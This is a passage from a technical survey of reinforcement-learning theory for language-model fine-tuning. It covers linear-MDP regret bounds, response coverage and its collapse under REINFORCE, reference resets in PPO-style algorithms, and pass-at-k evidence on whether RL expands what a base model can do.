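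For a four-token response, Zhong and Zhang's theorem requires at least d³ = 10⁴⁵ episodes. There are only 10²⁰ such responses, so if the scorer is deterministic, a learner could try every one and pick the best long before the theorem applies. With one feature per pair, the linear assumption therefore gives no advantage. A sharper analysis of linear MDPs would not change this, because the lower bound on regret, about d√(H³K), exceeds the maximum regret until K reaches about 4 × 10³⁰.

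### Treating the whole response as one action

If the learner chooses the entire response at once, there are no transitions, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, the response is the only action and H is 1. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning already has this form, because the state is just a list of earlier actions and the scorer rates only the finished text.

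They also argue that GRPO is close to supervised training, because every token of a response gets the same advantage. Without clipping and the reference penalty, its update resembles supervised training on the model's own responses, with positive weights for correct ones and negative weights for incorrect ones. In their experiments on math word problems and number puzzles, this simpler training performed about as well as GRPO.

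However, the bandit view does not depend on equal advantages, which are a design choice of GRPO. It requires only that the policy writes the response without outside input. If the model calls tools, it chooses later tokens after seeing their outputs, so a single action would have to specify what to write after every possible output.

Removing the transitions raises the number of actions from A to A^H, but the policy-optimization error in the regret proof grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm rises from 11.5 to about 11,500, which multiplies the error by a modest factor of about 32.

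The larger drawback of the bandit view is that a regret bound has to assume the reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response. Zhong and Zhang avoid this assumption, but for text their learner would have to see the score of every possible response after each episode. They remark that fixed rewards can be treated as known because linear transitions are harder to learn than linear rewards, but in text generation only the rewards are unknown.

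Suppose these features are the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer of a pretrained model after it has processed both texts. This layer size is common in models with around seven billion parameters. The table shows three regret bounds at d = 4,096 and H = 1, without constants and logarithms. The last bound is the standard rate for linear bandits, where the learner chooses one action per episode and the expected reward is linear in that action's features.

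| Bound | Regret | Episodes before it is informative | Episodes for an average loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO+ | d^(3/4)K^(3/4) + d^(5/2)√K | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | d^(3/2)√K | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹² |
| Linear bandits | d√K | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ |

The OPPO+ theorem also requires at least d³ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from learning transitions, which a bandit does not have. The InstructGPT run had 256,000 episodes, about 1/65 of the number needed for even the linear-bandit bound to be informative.

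The assumption of linear rewards is also strong. If an automatic checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0, a single linear function of the pretrained model's features must equal the correct reward for every response to every prompt. Under Jin and colleagues' error bound, a reward error of only 0.0001 could add an average loss of about 0.4 at this dimension.

A learned reward model usually satisfies the linear-reward assumption, because its last layer computes the score as a linear function of its own features. But the developer already has that layer's weights, so the reward function is known and the remaining problem is to find responses that score well. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) studies how well RLHF generalizes from limited data. It assumes linear rewards and a coverage condition, which requires the features in the dataset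 to span the whole feature space as the dataset grows.

The bandit view also makes the exact update impossible to compute. The OPPO+ update divides by a sum over all actions, which has 100,000 terms when each action is a token and 10^5,000 terms when each action is a 1,000-token response. Picking the response with the highest estimate plus bonus is also hard. Hosseini and colleagues note that this kind of choice requires maximizing a convex function, which is generally not a convex optimization problem, and they assume an oracle solves it. Language-model training avoids both calculations by sampling responses and taking small gradient steps.

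### Merging prefixes with the same future

Another way to reduce d is to use fewer states. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) observes that "no history ever repeats", so a learner cannot count how often it has visited one. It therefore maps histories to states that keep only what matters for the future. For text, two prefixes of equal length can share a state if every continuation earns the same reward after both.

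Merging prefixes that lead to the same future rewards can greatly reduce the dimension. Suppose the task is to write 1,000 digits whose sum is a multiple of 10. Only the last digit of the running sum matters, so ten states per step are enough. The transition table has 100 rows and 10 columns, and its rank is 10 instead of up to 10⁹⁹⁹.

Other tasks allow no merging. If the task is to write any 500 tokens and then repeat them, each of the A^500 possible first halves has a different correct continuation. A penalty for moving away from a reference model also prevents most merging, because the reward then depends on the reference model's probability for every token, which depends on the whole prefix.

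Even when merging is possible, the map depends on which continuations earn a reward, which the learner doesn't know. Merging can also remove text that a language model needs. If a checker reads only the final answer to a math problem, the reasoning before it doesn't affect the reward, so merging can discard it. In an MDP where the policy may be any function of the state, reasoning is useless, and the best policy writes the correct answer immediately. A real network often can't do this, because it uses the earlier tokens to compute the later ones.

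Prefixes with different futures can still have a compact description. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) arranges a system's predictions in a matrix with one row for each history and one column for each possible future. This matrix can have finite rank even with infinitely many different rows, because the rows may all be linear combinations of a few.

### Low rank in a language model's predictions

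Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured a matrix of this kind for real language models. They split text into "histories" and "futures", joined each history to each future, and recorded the model's logits for the next token. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant shared by all tokens, which they fixed by subtracting the average over the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per history and one column per pair of future and next token.

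Singular values measure how much each independent pattern contributes to a matrix. If they fall quickly, a low-rank matrix approximates the original well. For OLMo-7b, an open model, Golowich and colleagues found that the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). The rank needed for a given relative error stays constant as the matrix grows if the decay exponent is above 1/2, but must grow in proportion to the matrix if it is below 1/2. The exponent for the smaller OLMo-1b before training was only 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training. It appears early in pretraining.

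Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate text. They wrote the row of one prompt as a combination of the rows of other prompts, including random sequences of tokens, and generated continuations of the original prompt by combining the model's logits for the other prompts. These continuations were closer to the model's own distribution than those from several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

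Low logit rank restricts the probabilities that the policy assigns to tokens, whereas the low rank of a linear MDP restricts what happens after the policy has chosen a token. The transition table of text is an identity matrix whatever the policy's logits are. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has logit rank d if and only if a d-dimensional vector summarizes each prefix, each new token multiplies that vector by a matrix, and the next logits are linear in the result. But a vector with few coordinates can take a different value for every prefix. In that case, replacing prefixes with their vectors changes neither the number of states nor the rank of the transition table.

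Low logit rank does not make rewards easy to learn either. In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give an efficient algorithm that learns an approximately low-rank model from its logits. The algorithm must be able to query the logits for any sequence, because even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity problems, which theorists believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples alone. A developer can query the logits of the model being trained, but those logits reveal nothing about which responses a scorer will reward.

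The approximation is also coarse. For OLMo2-1b, the average error in the logits fell roughly as d^(−0.1), where d is the rank, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The learning theorem requires the error to fall as a much higher power of 1/d.

### Nearly linear Q-functions

OPPO+ uses the transition assumption mainly to conclude that a linear function can predict future rewards. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that, in the worst case, it is not enough to assume instead that the features of a good pretrained model approximately predict Q-values. The paper's counterexample has the same structure as text generation.

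In their example, a learner makes a series of two-way choices, which form a binary tree of depth H. This is equivalent to a language model with a vocabulary of two tokens writing a response of H tokens. One leaf, the only correct response, has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them, but a failed attempt rules out only one leaf, so finding the reward takes on the order of 2^H attempts.

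Each state in the tree gets its own unit vector as its features, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other. About H/δ² dimensions are enough for 2^H unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most δ in absolute value, and random vectors will do. At every level only one state can still lead to the reward, so a linear function with that state's vector as its weights predicts 1 there and at most δ in absolute value elsewhere. For policies that reach the reward only sometimes, the same vector works when scaled down. The Q-functions of all policies are therefore linear up to an error of δ, but the learner is not given the correct vector among the 2^H.

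Du and colleagues prove a similar result for linear transitions when the error is small only in each individual entry of the transition table. A matrix with rank in the thousands, up to a constant factor, can match every entry of an identity matrix with 10¹⁵ rows to within 0.1. But the errors in a row can add up to far more than 1, so the approximation is useless for predicting average values.

With A actions, the lower bound on the number of episodes is of the order of

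$$\min\big\{|S|,\;A^H,\;\exp(d\,\delta^2/16)\big\}$$

where |S| is the number of states. For long responses the exponential term is the smallest. With d = 4,096, it is about 6 × 10¹⁷ for δ = 0.4 but only about 13 for δ = 0.1. The theorem therefore does not show that features of this size with a small prediction error are useless. An error of 0.1 gives the higher number only if d is about 65,000, because more dimensions leave room for more nearly orthogonal vectors.

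The result also assumes the worst-case reward function and a learner that starts with no information about which response is correct. If a pretrained model gives the correct response a probability of 1 in 100, finding it takes about 100 samples, whatever the features are. Du and colleagues list a good starting distribution among the conditions that make efficient learning possible. If the optimal Q-function is exactly linear, polynomially many episodes are also enough in a deterministic system, so the exponential number needed in their tree is due entirely to the error in the linear approximation.

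Even when the features can represent the best policy exactly, finding it may take exponentially many trials. Suppose the only feature is +1 for the token "1" and −1 for the token "2", and the policy has a separate weight for each step. The signs of the weights can then select any sequence of tokens, including the best one. But H steps allow 2^H combinations of signs, and the learner may have to try most of them. Du and colleagues prove that the problem remains exponentially hard even if the features separate the best action from the alternatives by a clear margin. However, a learner that can imitate examples of optimal behavior needs only polynomially many examples. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning provide examples to imitate, although these are not always optimal.

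### What remains to be learned when the transitions are known

OPPO+ would not need its regression for text, because the next state is the longer text and the algorithm could evaluate it directly. But it would still lack the text's true value, which depends on the rewards of completions it may never have sampled. All the transitions are known in Du and colleagues' tree too, but the learner still needs exponentially many episodes because the reward is unknown.

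Known transitions do help if the reward has a simple form. In the problem that Hosseini and colleagues study, each action is a vector of d numbers, and its expected reward is the same linear function of these numbers in every state. The learner then has to estimate only d weights. Up to logarithms, the regret is

$$d\sqrt{T} + dD + w$$

where T is the number of actions taken and D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one history to another. The m^(w−1) features of the linear MDP do not appear in this bound. Exact planning can still take on the order of T × m^w operations, so the exponential cost moves from data to computation.

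For text, this reward assumption would mean that each token adds a fixed amount to the total reward wherever it occurs. The toy model violates this assumption because "12" has a total reward of 1 and "21" has a total reward of 0, although both contain the same tokens. A useful reward model for text has to let a token's value depend on its context, so the features must again describe combinations of tokens.

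### Features that change during training

Every theorem for linear MDPs assumes a feature map φ that is fixed before learning starts. OPPO+ relies on this when it computes its bonuses from the features of all past episodes. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lets the unknown weights and measures vary over time but still keeps φ fixed. When a language model is fine-tuned, the transition rule stays the same, since it only appends each token to the text, but gradient steps usually change the whole network, including the layers that compute the features.

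Recent measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes these layers only a little. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows a model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many components. The change was gradual, and much of it was in about ten components. The components that strengthened mostly related to formatting and the structure of reasoning, while those that weakened more often related to the content of the problem.

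*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning changes the base model's internal representation less than supervised fine-tuning does. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning altered some alignment-related behaviors, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards largely preserved them. The shifts in behavior correlated strongly with shifts in how the network represented the corresponding concepts.

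These results make frozen features a reasonable first approximation, but they do not show that the remaining change is harmless. In the GRPO run, the largest change in any component's average activity rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, so the features closest to the output changed most. A linear function on top of the network would use these features.

A small change in the features can also change a linear prediction a lot. With d = 4,096, the definition of a linear MDP allows a reward weight vector of length up to √d = 64. If a feature vector moves by 0.01 in the direction of a weight vector of that length, the predicted reward changes by 0.64. A move of the same size in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.01, but training does not move features in random directions, because its gradients come from the reward.

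Some theory therefore applies fixed features to the policy instead of the environment. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes its log-linear policies as a model of learning with frozen pretrained features. This avoids assuming linear transitions. However, the paper treats a whole response as one action, so its policy needs only one normalizing constant per prompt. A language model normalizes its probabilities at every token, using a constant that depends on the prefix. Even with frozen features, its log-probability for a whole response is therefore generally not a linear function of fixed features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

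Practical training could also move closer to the frozen-feature model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes training the output layer first and the rest of the network afterward. The features are fixed during the first stage, and the policy for each token is exactly log-linear in them. But the transition table is still an identity matrix, so the regret bounds for linear MDPs give no useful guarantee.

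## Exploration bonuses versus coverage by the pretrained model

The optimistic algorithms for linear MDPs can start from a uniform policy because their exploration bonuses lead them to try unfamiliar actions. Language-model fine-tuning normally has no such bonus, so the model can learn only from successes it already produces by chance.

Much of the theory of policy gradients assumes conditions that make exploration unnecessary. Lin and colleagues describe a line of work whose convergence rates contain a mismatch ratio, which compares how often the optimal policy visits a state with how often episodes start there. These rates are informative only if the ratio is bounded, which means that the starting states already cover the states the optimal policy visits. Other papers assume that the learner can easily reach all states, or that its data cover them. Lin and colleagues need none of these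 assumptions because their critic is optimistic.

In text generation, episodes start only at prompts. Every longer prefix has a starting probability of zero, so the mismatch ratio is infinite. Treating the whole response as one action avoids this because the prompts are then the only states. The guarantee then depends on how often the policy gives a good response to each prompt.

### Response coverage

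*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures this with response coverage:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses} \mid x)}\right]$$

Coverage is the expected number of attempts the model needs to give an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so smaller is better. If a model succeeds half the time on one prompt and a tenth of the time on another, it needs 2 and 10 attempts on average, and its coverage is 6. Hard prompts dominate the average. For example, if one prompt in a thousand has a success rate of one in a million, that prompt alone adds 1,000 to the coverage.

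The natural comparison is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It fails only if none of the N responses is optimal, which happens with probability at most C/N. For the two prompts, this bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% with 600 responses per prompt, although 38 are enough. Best-of-N needs no training, but it has to draw N responses every time someone uses the model.

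The paper therefore examines which training algorithms reach a near-optimal policy with numbers of samples and gradient steps that also depend on the base model's coverage. It calls an algorithm coverage-preserving if these numbers grow at most polynomially with C_base, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best possible reward.

A response is "optimal" if no other response to the same prompt gets a higher reward. With a checker, every correct response is optimal. With a learned reward model, the only optimal response may be odd text that the base model would practically never write, which makes C_base enormous. An extension of the theory handles this case by comparing the trained policy with any chosen policy instead of the best one.

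### How coverage can collapse during training

A good base model is not enough if the policy's coverage gets worse during training. The paper shows that this can happen with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient.

Its illustration has one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has a reward of 1, a good alternative has 0.8, and the other 100 have 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the alternative 1/3, and divides the rest equally, so its coverage is 16. Every response has its own parameter and the gradients are exact, which rules out sampling noise and interference between prompts. The gradient for the parameter of response y is

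$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

where J is the average reward, initially 0.33. This is 0.0625 × 0.67 ≈ 0.042 for the best response and 0.333 × 0.47 ≈ 0.157 for the alternative. The alternative's parameter grows almost four times as fast because the model gives that response more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward is 0.36, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 0.0625 to 0.0616.

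If this continues, the alternative gets almost all the probability and the gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if the best response has a probability of 0.001 and the alternative has the rest, one step changes the difference between their parameters by only 0.0004. Doubling the odds of the best response then takes more than a thousand steps, during which the average reward stays near 0.8.

A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this if it is weak enough to allow a near-optimal reward. With a penalty coefficient of 1/η, the optimal policy is proportional to π_base × exp(ηr), so a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the base model and far from the highest reward. To get within 0.01 of that reward in this example, the coefficient can be at most about 0.04. Once the best response's probability has fallen to 0.001, a penalty of that size roughly doubles the response's effective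 lead over the alternative, from 0.2 to 0.42, but the gradient still contains the factor 0.001. In the paper's run with this penalty, REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

The theorem uses a similar example, in which base coverage is 6 and the alternative has a reward of 1 − 3ε. Before the policy can get within ε of the best reward and stay there, its coverage must worsen to more than e^(1/(4√ε))/7. The average reward rises throughout this phase. The result holds without a KL penalty and with one of any strength. With a learning rate α of at most 0.2, the number of steps T satisfies

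$$T \;\ge\; \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

Without a penalty, the paper proves a much higher bound, 2e^(1/(16ε))/(315α). The table gives both bounds for α = 0.2.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Coverage worsens to more than | Minimum steps, any KL penalty | Minimum steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 (uninformative) | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
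| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The theorem's result is therefore striking only when ε is very small. Getting stuck also does little harm in its example, because a policy that always gives the alternative loses only 3ε. Getting stuck on the plateau in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 loses more, but the theorem's bounds do not cover that example.

The mechanism also needs rewards between the best and the worst. If every response gets either 0 or 1, the average reward for a prompt is the probability of a correct response, so coverage of that prompt improves whenever its average reward rises. The theorem is therefore more relevant to learned reward models and partial credit than to math problems with a right-or-wrong checker. With a checker, coverage of one prompt can still get worse while the average reward over many prompts rises, for example because the prompts share a network.

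### Resetting the reference policy

The paper's remedy is a strong KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself instead of to the base model. The paper calls the general scheme Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), and each round has three steps.

1. The algorithm makes the current policy π_t the new reference.
2. It maximizes the expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference. An exact solution would be proportional to π_t × exp(ηr).
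3. The resulting policy becomes π_{t+1}, and the next round starts from it.

The exact solution is the multiplicative update of OPPO+, with whole responses as actions and the true reward in place of Q-estimates. After t exact rounds,

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta r(x,y)}, \qquad J^* - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\log C_{\text{base}}}{\eta t}$$

Optimal responses gain probability in every round, so coverage cannot get worse. The number of rounds needed depends only on the logarithm of the base model's coverage, which is 1.8 for a coverage of 6. If the policy started by giving equal probability to 10^5,000 responses, only one of them correct, the logarithm would be about 11,500.

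In the example with 102 responses, the paper uses a penalty coefficient of about 1.3, roughly 30 times as large as with the fixed reference. With exact updates, the first round would raise the probability of the best response from 0.0625 to 0.10, and the reward would reach 0.99 in the 30th round. The actual run, with 100 gradient steps per round, also reached 0.99 in its 30th round, after 2,911 steps. With 10 steps per round, it took only 520 steps.

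The gain depends on taking several gradient steps per round. At the first step, the policy still equals the reference, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. An algorithm that resets the reference after every step is therefore identical to REINFORCE without a penalty.

Real training solves each round only approximately, and errors could build up. The paper proves that the final policy still comes within log(2C_base)/(ηT) of the best reward after T rounds if each policy is close enough to its exact target:

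$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\text{target}\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{64\,C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

For a base coverage of 6, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, this means 25 rounds with a KL divergence of at most about 10⁻⁶ in each, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.07% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that, on most prompts (at least 76% in this example), every policy in the run gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. Coverage may still collapse on the other prompts.

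### Guarantees for variants of PPO

PPO-NoClip is a version of PPO that follows this scheme. In each round, it samples a batch of responses from the reference policy and reuses the batch for many gradient steps. It weights each reward by the importance ratio of the whole response and subtracts a KL penalty estimated from the same batch.

The convergence theorem covers log-linear policies with a frozen feature vector for each pair of prompt and whole response. The reward must be exactly linear in the same features. The theorem sets η to 1/B, where B is the largest norm of a feature vector times the norm of the reward's weight vector. The proof shows that no response's probability rises by more than a factor of e⁸ ≈ 3,000 within a round, and that none falls more than a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55 below its target. These bounds are loose, but they do not depend on the number of responses, and they keep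 the gradient from vanishing far from the target.

The paper applies the same approach to algorithms that use regression instead of importance ratios. KimiPO, which models the method behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, fits the log of each response's probability ratio to the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Rebel-OnPolicy fits the difference in log ratios between two responses to the same prompt to the difference in their rewards, so it doesn't need the average reward. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and R is the largest absolute reward.

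| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | C_base B³/ε³ | d C_base B³/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite (with clipping) | No bound | C_base R³ log(number of policies)/ε³ |
| KimiPO | C_base^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d times the number of steps |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | C_base B³/ε³ | C_base B³/ε³ |

For C_base = 6, B = 1, d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, PPO-NoClip needs 6,000 steps and 25 million responses by this count. The InstructGPT run made about 4,000 updates with 256,000 responses, so the bound is far closer to practice than any of the linear-MDP bounds. But B = 1 is the best case for rewards of up to 1. If the weight vector has length 64, which the definition of a linear MDP allows at this dimension, both of PPO-NoClip's requirements grow by a factor of about 260,000. The constants are also large, and one error bound for a single round contains 190e⁹, or about 1.5 million.

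### What clipping contributes

PPO-Lite adds clipping to PPO-NoClip. Its theorem covers policies of any form, including neural networks, and doesn't require the importance ratios to stay small during training.

Clipping limits how much a single response can distort the estimate. Suppose a batch has 512 responses, and one with a reward of 1 is 1,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old policy that generated it. Without clipping, this response adds almost 2 to the estimated average reward, although the true average can't exceed 1. If the algorithm clips ratios at 7.4, the response adds only 0.014. The required batch size then depends on the clipping limit rather than the largest ratio.

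The limits must be wide enough to leave the target policy unclipped. For η = 1/R, the paper clips ratios to the interval from e⁻² ≈ 0.14 to e² ≈ 7.4. A tighter interval requires a stronger penalty. With rewards between −1 and 1, an upper limit of 1.2 corresponds to a KL coefficient of about 11. The 2017 PPO paper introduced clipping as an alternative to the KL penalty, but the later paper uses the penalty to define a target close to the current policy and clipping to make the objective easier to estimate from samples. The later paper leaves open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

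The theorem for PPO-Lite also assumes that the algorithm can do the hardest part of the optimization, which is to find a policy in every round that almost maximizes the clipped objective. The policy class must also contain the exact target. The objective includes the true KL divergence over all possible responses, which a program could only estimate for text. The paper bounds the number of gradient steps only for log-linear policies with a lower clipping limit of at most e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 and an upper limit of at least e⁵ ≈ 148. With limits this wide, no ratio is ever clipped, so the algorithm behaves exactly like PPO-NoClip.

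### How far deployed recipes meet the premises

Treating a response as one action does not fit agents that call tools. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that probability ratios for whole responses can be very large.

Assuming frozen features and exactly linear rewards simplifies every recipe that trains the whole network. The objectives of PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite also differ from GRPO's, because they use the raw reward instead of normalized advantages. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward would not change the expected gradient without clipping, but it can with clipping, because a positive reward can become negative and the sign determines which clipping limit applies.

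Developers could easily use the KL penalty and the resets, but many recent recipes have no penalty, and InstructGPT kept a fixed reference. According to the paper's survey, DeepSeekMath reset the reference when it retrained its reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, reset it periodically. The ProRL team reset it because the penalty toward a fixed reference had come to dominate the loss and slow learning.

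Penalties, when used, are usually much weaker than in the theorems. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04, whereas the theorem for PPO-NoClip uses at least 1 for rewards of up to 1. Training recipes also commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which are probably too few to bring the policy within 10⁻⁶ of its target.

Kimi K1.5 and K2 come closest because they measure probability ratios from the current policy, which resets the reference every round. KimiPO differs from their published procedure only in its optimizer and in using separate responses to estimate the average reward. Its guarantee still requires log-linear policies and a penalty that becomes stronger as ε shrinks.

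### Fewer scored responses, but not less sampling

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine whether deliberate exploration can make up for a poor base model. They keep separate counts of the responses an algorithm samples and the responses it submits for scoring.

Their analysis also treats a response as one action and uses log-linear policies. The target is the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. Their coverage coefficient C_cov is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of that policy's probability to the base model's. This is stricter than response coverage, which averages over prompts.

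An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration term to the training objective and needs only about d²/ε² scored responses, however bad the base model's coverage is. But this term makes the objective non-convex, and nobody knows whether a computer can optimize it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that there is no way around the sampling cost in the worst case. For rewards on a scale of 1, an algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of order

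$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\text{cov}}\big\}$$

In the proof, an algorithm must find one good response that the base model rarely gives. It can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes about C_cov attempts. Or it can guess parameters that make the response likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension d.

For d = 4,096, the first two terms are equal at β = 1/16, where both are about 3,000. At this dimension, the lower bound is therefore at most a few thousand samples, up to a constant. It becomes severe only when d is larger and β is smaller. The bound applies to algorithms with or without exploration bonuses.

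Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and draws a number of samples polynomial in C_cov. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that the earlier data cover poorly. It chooses these pairs with the same kind of uncertainty measure that OPPO+ uses as a bonus. The algorithm then fits a linear reward model and generates new responses by sampling from the base model and rejecting most of the samples.

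These bounds are polynomial but still very large. For d = 4,096, β = 1/16 and ε = 0.1, they come to about 4 × 10⁹ scored responses and 5 × 10²¹ × C_cov samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The trained policy also needs on the order of C_cov samples from the base model for every response it gives. Foster and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable, because no algorithm that explores only with its own trained log-linear policies can be efficient in both scores and computing time.

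These exploration methods are most useful where scores are hard to obtain, as with human ratings or slow formal proofs. With a fast automatic checker, most of the computation goes into generating the responses, and in the worst case a bonus cannot remove that computation.

### Pass-at-k experiments

If coverage limits what training can achieve, reinforcement learning should mostly make the base model's existing good responses more frequent. Researchers test this with pass-at-k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass-at-1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass-at-k for large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

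A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. Suppose training raises the success rate on one of the two prompts from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers it on the other from 0.1 to 0.001. Pass-at-1 rises from 30% to 48%, but pass-at-20 falls from 94% to 51%, and response coverage worsens from 6 to about 500.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass-at-k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass-at-1 on the training problems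 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass-at-256 steadily fell.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six, including PPO and GRPO, and measured how far each trained model's pass-at-1 fell short of the base model's pass-at-256. On problems similar to the training set, all six gaps were between 42.6 and 43.9 points. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass-at-1 but greatly lowered pass-at-128. This agrees with the theorem that a KL penalty does not reliably preserve coverage. However, these experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, so the theorem's mechanism can't explain the loss. Shared parameters and sampling noise are more likely causes.

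Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

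The study also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned probabilities to the trained model's responses that were typical of its own most likely responses. This supports the view that training selects from what the base model already does, although two problems are a very small sample.

These results do not show that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 23% chance of solving it in 256, so a failure at k = 256 doesn't mean that the model can't solve it. Increasing the number of training responses per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass-at-k, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass-at-k at every k they tested.

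Other research examines when training does more than amplify existing behavior. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* cites two examples, ProRL and a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues argue that language models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

A base model's coverage of a hard problem may not predict whether it can learn to solve that problem. Suppose the problem requires two skills, and the base model applies each correctly 1% of the time, independently of the other. It then solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely for most runs to learn from. Training on easier problems that need only one of the skills might raise each success rate to 90%, and the model would then solve the hard problem 81% of the time.

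In two theoretical papers, the choice of training problems provides some of the exploration that bonuses provide in a linear MDP. Bu and colleagues (2026) prove that training in stages can need exponentially fewer samples than training directly on the final task. Yu Huang and colleagues (2026) show that training on problems of mixed difficulty can help a model progress from easy problems to hard ones.

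## Response length and the limits of per-token clipping

Even if the base model produces some correct responses, an update can make the policy worse. PPO clips the importance ratio of each token separately to prevent this. But the reward depends on the whole response, and small changes in the probabilities of many tokens can greatly change the probability of the response.

### The gap between the surrogate and the true improvement

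The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The new policy is therefore ρ₁ρ₂⋯ρ_H times as likely as the old one to write it, where ρ_h is the importance ratio at step h. Weighting the old policy's responses y by this product gives the exact change in expected reward:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\rho_h-1\Big)\Big]$$

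PPO's surrogate uses a sum instead of the product. Without clipping and the baseline, it is

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\rho_h-1)\Big]$$

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01. The response's probability rises by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, but the surrogate gives a factor of 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11. If every ratio is 0.99 instead, the true factor is about 0.00004 and the surrogate gives −9, even though a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. Clipping changes nothing in either case, because all the ratios are well inside the usual interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

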